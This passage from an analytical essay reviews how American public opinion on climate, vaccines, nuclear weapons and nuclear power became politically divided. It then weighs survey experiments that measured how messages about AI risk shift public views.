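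The parties divided most among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming. In this group, the gap between the parties on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, compared with 9 to 11 among people who said they knew more. This seems to contradict both Zaller, who expects attentive people to divide most when leaders disagree, and Kahan's later survey, in which the gap was widest among people who knew the most science. Krosnick and his colleagues suggest that people who already knew about the subject had firm opinions, while the rest looked to leaders they trusted. The same people could have reacted differently in 1997, when the issue was new, than they did ten years later.

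But the samples were small. If about a sixth of each sample identified strongly with each party, chance alone could change any one of these gaps by around 17 points, so the widening of all four is better evidence than the size of any one change. The results for people who knew little are even less certain.

### Doubt as a product

Some groups that campaigned against the Kyoto treaty represented fossil fuel companies. The tobacco industry had already used a similar strategy.

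In the early 1950s, after researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies turned to John Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They planned to create a controversy among researchers by giving more prominence to scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease.

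SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes a 1969 document in which the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." Smokers had less reason to quit as long as the danger seemed uncertain, so the company did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe. Three years later, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy in a memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

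Americans increasingly came to believe that smoking caused cancer, despite the tobacco companies' campaign. Gallup found that 44% believed it in 1958 and 78% in 1968, four years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. The companies may still have slowed the change, and a delay of even a few years would have led to many deaths. Decades later, they told courts that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. The historian Robert Proctor describes this defence in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

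Supran (2024), an environmental scientist and committed critic of the oil industry, told a Senate committee that oil companies copied the tobacco strategy. Exxon's scientists had warned its executives in 1982 that climate change could be catastrophic, and most of their warming forecasts proved accurate. But when the government scientist James Hansen brought the issue to national attention in 1988, Exxon decided to emphasise uncertainty. In a 1991 strategy document, coal and electricity companies proposed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

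The most detailed plan is the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*. Its goal was for most Americans to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science and so raise questions with Congress. The plan included proposed surveys of the public before and during the campaign. It leaked, and a speaker in the House of Representatives attacked it that April, according to the Congressional Record (1998).

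Supran also calculates that between 1992 and 2017 ExxonMobil gave $39 million to 73 organisations that denied climate change. ExxonMobil disputes his research and has accused him of producing it for a political campaign, but the quotations from the industry's own documents leave little doubt about what the companies intended.

It is hard to establish how much the campaign to spread doubt about global warming changed public opinion. Belief in global warming rose steeply among Democrats, so the campaign did not work on everybody. Tobacco companies had also spread doubt about the harms of smoking for decades without creating a comparable division between the parties. Something besides the campaign itself must have made doubt about the climate more persuasive to Republicans.

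The companies may have had more influence through politicians and commentators than through their own advertisements. Conservative broadcasters such as Rush Limbaugh attacked the evidence for warming in the 1990s, and by 2002 political consultants were advising Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters.

### Did Democrats push Republicans away?

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change partly because they kept hearing about it from Democrats. People can reject a position because of a signal from the opposing party, which political scientists call an out-group cue. For example, a Republican who sees Al Gore on the news every week may conclude that worrying about the climate is something Democrats do.

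Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate scepticism yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to measure how often party politicians and other possible influences appeared in news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with signals from politicians, especially Democrats. Their experiment with 3,000 Americans further supported the idea that such signals cause scepticism.

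The events of 2008 fit this explanation. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, held nearly the same position on climate change as Barack Obama, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016). If Republicans had simply followed McCain, the party gap should have narrowed, but it grew from 35 points in March 2008 to 41 points by 2010, after Obama had become president. Republicans also heard from other leaders, many of whom rejected McCain's position.

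An important weakness of the polling evidence is that the same event could affect both who appears in the news and what the public thinks. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that attention to climate change there responded to news stories and outside events. A proposed law on emissions, for example, could bring more Democrats onto the news and also directly make Republicans more sceptical. The economy collapsed in the same years, and worry about jobs may have made expensive climate policies less attractive. The 14 years of polling provide only 56 quarters of data, too few to separate all these influences reliably. The experiment avoids this problem, but it can't show how much of the change over 25 years came from Democratic voices.

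The policies themselves may also have put Republicans off. In 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported that 55% of Republicans accepted a statement about rising temperatures when the proposed solution was free-market green technology, compared with 22% when it was government regulation. Democrats usually proposed regulation, so it is hard to tell whether Republicans disliked the speaker or the proposal.

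There is stronger evidence that leaders mattered in some way. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with scientists. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more or less likely to doubt evolution. A general distrust of science would not produce this pattern. Politicians and commentators were arguing about the climate at the time and said much less about evolution, so people who followed the news could learn from it only about climate change.

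Even if Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats would not necessarily have done better to keep quiet. Congress can pass a law only if someone proposes it, and Democratic voters became much more convinced of the danger over the same period. But their findings are a reason for campaigners to recruit well-known supporters from both parties before one party's politicians dominate the coverage.

### Vaccines: a late division

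For a long time, parents' disagreements over vaccines did not follow party lines. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which Andrew Wakefield made famous in 1998, worried parents on the left as well as the right. In 2009, Pew found that 71% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats wanted childhood vaccination to be compulsory.

An early political fight broke out over the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. Regulators approved the vaccine in 2006, and several states soon considered requiring it for schoolgirls. Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, ordered such a requirement in 2007, but the legislature overturned it. Opponents objected that the state was overruling parents, that the vaccine might encourage sex, and that the manufacturer had lobbied for the rules.

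Fowler and Gollust (2015), in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, studied news coverage of this dispute and of a 2009 argument over breast cancer screening. Neither subject was controversial at first. According to Wesleyan University's *Fowler on the Effects of Politicization of Vaccines in the Media*, once journalists began to quote politicians or describe party conflict, they kept doing so even as they covered the subject less often.

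The dispute returned in 2011, when Michele Bachmann, a Republican candidate for president, attacked Perry's order. Journalists were still mentioning it in stories about measles in early 2015, according to a summary of the research on The Society Pages. Perry and Bachmann were both Republicans, so the public could have learned from them that vaccination was political, but not which side each party was on.

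*Controversy undermines support for state mandates on the human papillomavirus vaccine* (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010) describes an online experiment in which people were less willing to support a mandate if they learned that it was controversial. Support for vaccination in general stayed the same. Fowler and Gollust's later research is more worrying because it found that political coverage weakened people's faith in advice from doctors and officials, as American Pharmaceutical Review reports in *Media Coverage of Political Disputes about Vaccines and other Public Health Measures*. The two studies measured different things, and trust in medical advice could fall well before people turn against other vaccines.

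The HPV dispute did not immediately produce a large party gap on childhood vaccines, as Pew's surveys show. The wording of the question changed between 2014 and 2019, from whether all children should have to be vaccinated to whether healthy children should need vaccination to attend public school:

| Year | Democrats for a requirement | Republicans for a requirement | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
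| 2009 | 71% | 71% | 0 points |
| 2014 | 76% | 65% | 11 points |
| 2019 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| 2023 | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| 2025 | 86% | 52% | 34 points |

The large change came after 2019, and almost all of it was among Republicans. The most likely cause is the COVID-19 pandemic. The political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in March 2020, days after the emergency began, and found that Democrats and Republicans already differed in how worried they were and what they did to protect themselves. By then, President Trump had spent weeks playing down the threat. The parties had therefore divided over the disease before anyone could be vaccinated against it.

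In May 2020, according to Pew, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would get a COVID-19 vaccine if one were available. By August 2021, 86% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had received at least one dose. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply follow their leaders, because Trump's government had paid for the vaccines' rapid development and Trump himself recommended them. When he did so at a rally in Alabama that August, some of his supporters booed.

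By that time, many other Republican politicians and broadcasters were attacking vaccine requirements, and a Democratic president was promoting vaccination. Republicans may have followed those politicians and broadcasters, reacted against the president, or objected to compulsion for their own reasons. Experiments on endorsements have had mixed results and do not show which mattered most.

Republican support for school vaccine requirements fell by 22 points between 2019 and 2023. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary only in February 2025, so his appointment, a common explanation for the gap on childhood vaccines, cannot have caused it. Kennedy may have reinforced the change, and his influence may grow. In June 2025, he dismissed every member of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, and in January 2026 his department announced a shorter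 list of vaccines for all children. Parents may now have to choose between their doctor's advice and the government's.

### Nuclear weapons: the public ahead of its leaders

The dispute over nuclear weapons in the 1980s began mainly outside the leadership of the political parties. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists took the proposal, known as the freeze, to town meetings and churches. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot.

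Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in 1982. President Reagan opposed it, arguing that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage. The House rejected a similar resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

Polls usually found that around 70% of Americans or more supported a nuclear freeze, although President Reagan opposed it. But support fell steeply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat. Most people also didn't choose a president based on this issue. In 1984, Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan. In 1987, Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves, since the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who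 wanted an agreement.

### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

In the autumn of 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues issued a new warning that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war, together with dust, could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". They calculated that in their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, the interiors of northern continents would cool to between −15 and −25 °C for weeks or months. Biologists working with them wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

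Sagan, an astronomer, was already famous for presenting the television series *Cosmos*. On 30 October, he described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and a large public conference was held the next day. The journal *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. By then, Sagan had also discussed nuclear winter on television after *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that around 100 million Americans watched.

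Critics accused Sagan of publicizing the results before other scientists could examine them, and of using uncertain science to argue for disarmament. The first charge was only partly fair. About 100 scientists had discussed the work at a private meeting in April 1983, and Sagan's group revised it before publication. But most researchers, and nearly all journalists, had no full paper to check when the *Parade* article appeared.

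The calculations simplified the atmosphere to a single column of air and left out the seasons and the oceans, which hold heat. In 1985, the US National Research Council called severe cooling a clear possibility but stressed how uncertain it was. A year later, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much less cooling. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very unlikely, though they still expected serious damage to harvests. Newspapers and opponents of disarmament took up the phrase "nuclear autumn".

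Sagan lost more credibility in 1991, after he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt the climate across much of southern Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and the effects stayed mostly local. The nuclear winter hypothesis later gained support. From 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used modern climate models and found that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet for a decade, though other researchers still dispute how much smoke such fires would produce.

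It is hard to say whether Sagan's publicity changed American opinion. Many people already expected a nuclear war to be catastrophic. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in 1984 that 89% of Americans thought nobody could win an all-out nuclear war, so a new reason to fear one could hardly have raised that share. Surveys before and after *The Day After* also found little change in views on arms policy. The *Parade* article, the film and the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany all came within a few weeks, so pollsters could not have separated their effects.

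The warning about nuclear winter may have influenced political leaders more than the public. Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter by Soviet and American scientists had given him a strong motive to act. His recollection is weak evidence of what caused a treaty, but it suggests that a public warning can influence leaders without changing poll results.

Sagan's critics and defenders draw different lessons from the episode. Because he publicised the findings before the paper was published, opponents had a fair complaint about procedure, and when the first estimates shrank, they could present the revision as a defeat. But if he had waited for the models to improve, he would have missed the years when voters and governments were paying the most attention. He could have avoided part of the problem by publishing the paper and the magazine article on the same day, and by presenting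 the range of estimates rather than emphasising the worst.

### Nuclear power: accidents and frames

Opinion on nuclear power followed a different course. CBS News asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants:

| Survey | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania | 46% |
| 1986, after the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union | 34% |
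| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan | 43% |

Polls showed low support after each accident, and support later recovered. A few polls could hardly give clearer evidence that the accidents changed opinion. But the facts of an accident do not determine how people interpret it, as William Gamson and Andre Modigliani argued in a 1989 study of how the American media covered nuclear power between 1945 and Chernobyl. They sorted coverage from television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns into "packages", each with a central idea, or frame, for interpreting events.

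Until the late 1960s, nuclear power was almost always presented as a sign of progress, with its peaceful use making up for the horror of the bomb. When part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, journalists gave it little attention because they had no story about nuclear power that an accident would fit.

By 1979, activists and other critics had framed the case against nuclear power in several ways. Some argued that the industry hid its mistakes and answered to nobody, and others that renewable energy was a better path. After the accident at Three Mile Island, many journalists and cartoonists portrayed nuclear power as a runaway technology, a force that people had released and could no longer control. The accident caused little measurable harm to health but received enormous coverage. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened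 in cinemas 12 days before the accident.

Gamson and Modigliani thought media coverage and public opinion influenced each other, with people also drawing on their own experience and conversations. Their study therefore can't show how far support would have fallen if journalists had framed Three Mile Island differently. But the comparison with the Fermi accident suggests that an accident has less effect if people have not yet heard an argument that helps them interpret it.

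Opinion on nuclear power is also hard to explain if people simply copy their leaders. In 2023, President Biden supported nuclear power as part of his climate strategy, and many members of Congress from both parties supported it too. Yet Gallup found that Republicans remained much more favourable towards it than Democrats. Perhaps Democratic voters were listening to environmental groups, or had formed their opinions after Three Mile Island and kept them. Their leaders may also have said too little about nuclear power for most voters to notice.

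Support for nuclear power has since grown in both parties. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025) reports that 59% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020. Pew Research Center found that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats were in favour, and that the parties were closer on nuclear power than on any other energy source. Gallup asked more generally about the use of nuclear energy that year and found 74% of Republicans but only 46% of Democrats in favour, so whether most Democrats support it depends on the question asked.

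Between 2022 and 2026, support for nuclear power grew in both parties, but the gap between them widened from 10 points to 16. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), the share of Republicans who want the federal government to encourage nuclear power rose from 42% to 54%, while the share of Democrats rose from 32% to 38%.

High energy prices, concern about the climate and data centres' demand for electricity have all given people reasons to reconsider nuclear power. Democrats can support it because it produces little carbon dioxide, while Republicans can support it without mentioning the climate.

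Many people who favour nuclear power still don't want a plant nearby. In Gallup (2026), 53% opposed one in their area, down from 63% in 2001. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that has long worked for the nuclear industry, argues that opinion is no longer polarized, because most Americans only somewhat favour or somewhat oppose nuclear energy. The firm's industry ties are a reason for caution, but if most views are as weak as it suggests, another accident could change them quickly.

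### What long-run records cannot show

These disputes are only a few cases, nearly all from the United States, and they overlap. The same parties, broadcasters and voters took part in the climate and vaccine disputes while Democrats and Republicans were moving apart on many other subjects. A researcher who counts climate change and vaccines as two independent examples of leaders dividing the public may be counting one broader change twice. Comparisons with other countries help a little. Guber notes that people on the left also worry more about climate change than people on the right in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain, so American party leaders cannot be the whole explanation.

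Pollsters also tend to start asking about a subject after it has become news. In 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, Gallup first asked whether global warming had begun. Pew first asked a comparable question about vaccines in 2009, after the dispute over the HPV vaccine. Without earlier figures, nobody can be sure how long the parties had agreed or how firmly people held their opinions.

The most serious problem is which disputes researchers choose to study. They have written hundreds of papers about climate change because the parties divided over it, and far fewer about subjects that did not divide them. In the 1980s, for example, scientists warned that common industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers questioned the evidence, as oil companies later did with climate change, and some members of Reagan's government resisted regulation. Yet Reagan supported the Montreal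 Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted the chemicals, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0.

Americans have also argued for decades about the safety of genetically modified food, with campaigners, companies and scientists on opposing sides, but Pew found in 2016 that Democrats and Republicans held much the same views on it.

The ozone dispute had industry opposition, alarming forecasts and calls for regulation, all of which people have blamed for the division over climate change. One difference is that manufacturers could develop substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals at a modest cost, while replacing fossil fuels would affect almost everything people buy. To find out which differences matter, researchers would have to list scientific disputes before knowing how each one ended, then compare those that divided the parties with those that didn't.

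## Experiments that put AI risk arguments to the public

Researchers and campaigners have shown people arguments about AI risk and measured their reactions, because the dispute is too recent for decades of polling to exist. Their studies vary greatly in quality, and the ones that randomly assigned people to different messages deserve the most weight.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

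Critics such as Gebru and Lennard say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except 1,500 people in Britain in the second experiment.

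Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Only the third study asked for all three ratings.

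The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, their ratings of present harms should have fallen:

| Change in ratings of present harms after extinction headlines | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
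| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only statistically clear change is the rise of 0.18 in the first study, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause. In the second study, people thought present harms would have less impact but were more likely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard. By that standard, the fall in impact narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the rise in likelihood missed it by a wide margin (0.37).

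The fall in impact did not recur in the third study. The two estimates are about equally precise, and their average is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small enough to be due to chance. If the fall is real, contrast could explain it, because a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

People in the third study considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is strange because existential harms could include human extinction. Some may have been thinking of the impact on their own lives, or may not have taken the statements about extinction literally.

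These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But a survey experiment can't test the part of Lennard's charge that concerns journalists and politicians, who have limited space and time and might drop one subject for another even if their audience can worry about both.

### Political statements about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments about the economy instead of extinction. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, who promised higher productivity and new jobs in an optimistic version, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in a pessimistic one, and did both in a balanced one. These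 participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and offered people a choice of three petitions on the website Change.org, one to match each statement. The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with a control group that read no statement:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene (control group: 64%) | Mention job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign any petition (control group: 45%) |
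|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore true of two of the three statements. The optimistic statement mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement made them less willing to sign the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement made people more eager for politicians to act, but no more willing to sign either petition themselves.

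Most people who said they would sign a petition didn't. About 43% of all participants chose a petition during the survey, but only around 3% signed one on the website. The researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows that the statements affected promises to sign, but not whether they affected actual signing.

Opinions showed little sign of hardening. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic. Part of this pattern may arise because someone who already mentions job losses can't begin to mention them. Still, people with opposing views ended up closer together. The researchers found more polarized choices of petition in a few groups, such as people over 65 and those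 who disliked technology, but they looked at many groups, and some would differ by chance.

The effects on policy views had disappeared by the time the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, about two months later. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, and that news may have distracted participants from all three statements.

In this experiment, "politicizing" AI means that an invented politician with no party talks about it. Climate change became political when people learned which party was on which side, and that kind of politicization could have quite different results.

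### Scientists, journalists and AI's use of energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested another argument about present harms. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text, a text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings, or a text warning that AI's electricity consumption could rival that of whole countries. They attributed the information in each text to either scientists or a news article.

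On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 21 points and the negative text lowered it by 29. Opinions on regulation moved much less. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5 points on a scale of the same length, and the positive text lowered it by 4, though that drop could be due to chance. The positive text raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15 points, perhaps because the text was about saving energy in buildings.

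The negative text also affected views on subjects it didn't mention. People who read it expected AI to be about 10 points worse for humanity in general, while the positive text had no such effect. A complaint about electricity may make people warier of AI as a whole, though the researchers did not ask about catastrophe.

An argument changed people's beliefs in this experiment, but readers of every text felt slightly less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Perhaps they had not realised beforehand how much there was to know.

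In Brodeur and his colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether the information came from scientists or journalists. The source clearly affected only one measured outcome, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But the source was identified by just a few words in a paragraph, with no name, face or party, and both versions reported the same research. When messengers mattered in the climate experiments, they were usually politicians whose party was obvious. The result therefore does not mean that Hinton, a senator and the head of an AI company would be equally persuasive.

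### What happens when the other side answers

Most of these participants read one argument and no reply to it. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts describes four small polls from 2024 in which replies seem to have made a large difference. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate.

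In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people had lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 had raised it and 12 had not changed it. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split this lopsided would happen about once in 80 such polls. Many of those who became less worried said they found the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled the researchers until they realized that the counterarguments could explain it.

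Estimates of AI risk rose when the counterarguments were removed. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The evidence from AI Impacts is weak because it compared separate polls instead of randomly deciding who would see the counterarguments. The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with buttons gave lower estimates from the start, and people with sliders changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find their old answer again.

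Earlier research on persuasion makes the result more plausible. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined many experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also present the opposing case. Two-sided messages were more persuasive if they refuted the opposing case, but less persuasive if they only mentioned it. AI Impacts had only listed the counterarguments. A reader of the post suggested adding a response to each one, which might have cancelled the counterarguments' effect.

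People who had seen both sides may have judged the risk better, so a fall in the estimates doesn't mean the arguments failed. For campaigners on either side, the lesson is that an opponent's point is more persuasive if nobody answers it.

AI Impacts also included a control argument, which claimed that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. The poll introduced it as a reason to think that AI threatens humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. People's ratings of how compelling an argument is may therefore be a poor measure of whether it changes their minds.

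The least effective argument, though campaigners use it constantly, was that many experts are worried. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Before reading any arguments, participants had given an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so those who trusted the experts had a reason to lower theirs. The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a rival species did less well. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily differ in another poll.

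### Surveys before and after a message

Several studies have asked people about AI risk before and after showing them a message, but had no control group. This design is weaker because participants can usually guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

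That is a much larger rise than in the AI Impacts polls. Videos and full articles may be more persuasive than short arguments, but some of the difference could also come from participants trying to be helpful. The group also reports that awareness rose among 40% of participants on average, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of human extinction or mentioned it for the first time. For the probability estimates, the group counted any rise as a sign that the message had worked and treated a fall the same as no change, so a message that made some people less worried would have appeared to have no effect on them.

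Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes reading about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. In the main AI Impacts poll, which recorded each person's estimate before and after, only 20% raised theirs. The materials and questions differed, but people may also report a change because the question suggests they should have had one.

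The most detailed before-and-after study took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results for the 89 of about 180 people in the room who completed surveys both before and after the event.

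The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The movement depended on how much they already knew:

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
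| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Krosnick found a similar pattern in 1997, when people who knew little about global warming moved most. The two experts who moved down are too few to interpret, though Kestin and Soares suggest experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections.

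The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their estimate tended to become more confident too. Their views had therefore hardened, but the researchers didn't test them with a new counterargument afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether people had also become more resistant to one.

The audience was not representative of the public, most of whom would not attend an event about a book with that title. Attendees' estimates were already very high before the event, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many attendees filled in only one survey or neither. The speaker co-wrote the study, although the surveys were anonymous. Still, the event shows that people can hear objections to a warning and leave more worried, at least when the speaker answers the objections and the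 audience came to hear that speaker.

### Votes at public debates

A debate gives each side a proper advocate. On 22 June 2023 in Toronto, four people who work on AI debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it, according to the organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

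The audience voted before and after the debate. The opening vote was 67% for the motion and 33% against, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The technology blog Global Nerdy reports that the opponents gained 4 percentage points by the end, so they won under the contest's rules, although a clear majority still supported the motion.

A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that 92% of the audience had said they could change their minds, and concludes that they largely didn't. The totals can't establish this, because the net change would also have been 4 points if 20% of the audience had switched to the opponents and 16% had switched the other way. The electronic voting failed at the end, so some people may have had to vote later by email and others may not have voted. A few missing voters on one side could produce a shift of this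 size.

A choice between two sides is also a crude measure of belief. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 60% to 20% might still vote that AI poses a threat. An earlier debate, on whether to distrust the promises of AI, let people say they were undecided, and 29% did so at the start. The journalist who covered it for VICE in *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* began as an opponent of the motion and changed sides during the evening. The Toronto figures would have captured a switch like that, but they don't measure how much anyone's worry rose or fell.

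### Message tests by campaign groups

Campaigners usually want to know which of several messages to use, so many of their tests compare messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve this. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

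Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six themes.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them changes an opinion. If all 18 messages made people more worried, one would still come last. The AI Impacts control argument is also a reason to doubt that the messages people find most compelling are the ones that change their opinions. Each theme had only three messages, and the low score for mental health came largely from one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

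Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain their result with a theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and they predict that most of the public will dismiss a warning that everyone will die. Their test does not show this, because people who chose a message about jobs over one about extinction did not necessarily dismiss the message about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried about catastrophe after reading about it, and Tannenbaum's meta-analysis found no general tendency for frightening messages to backfire.

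Other groups have tested messages about the economy and children. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on experiments with more than 1,000 political videos. Those that combined AI with economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. In one, the speaker warns that AI could eliminate most jobs within five years and promises a new job to everyone who loses theirs, paid for by corporations and billionaires. The firm measured support for the party, so viewers may have liked the promise without becoming more worried about AI. The firm also works for the Democratic side.

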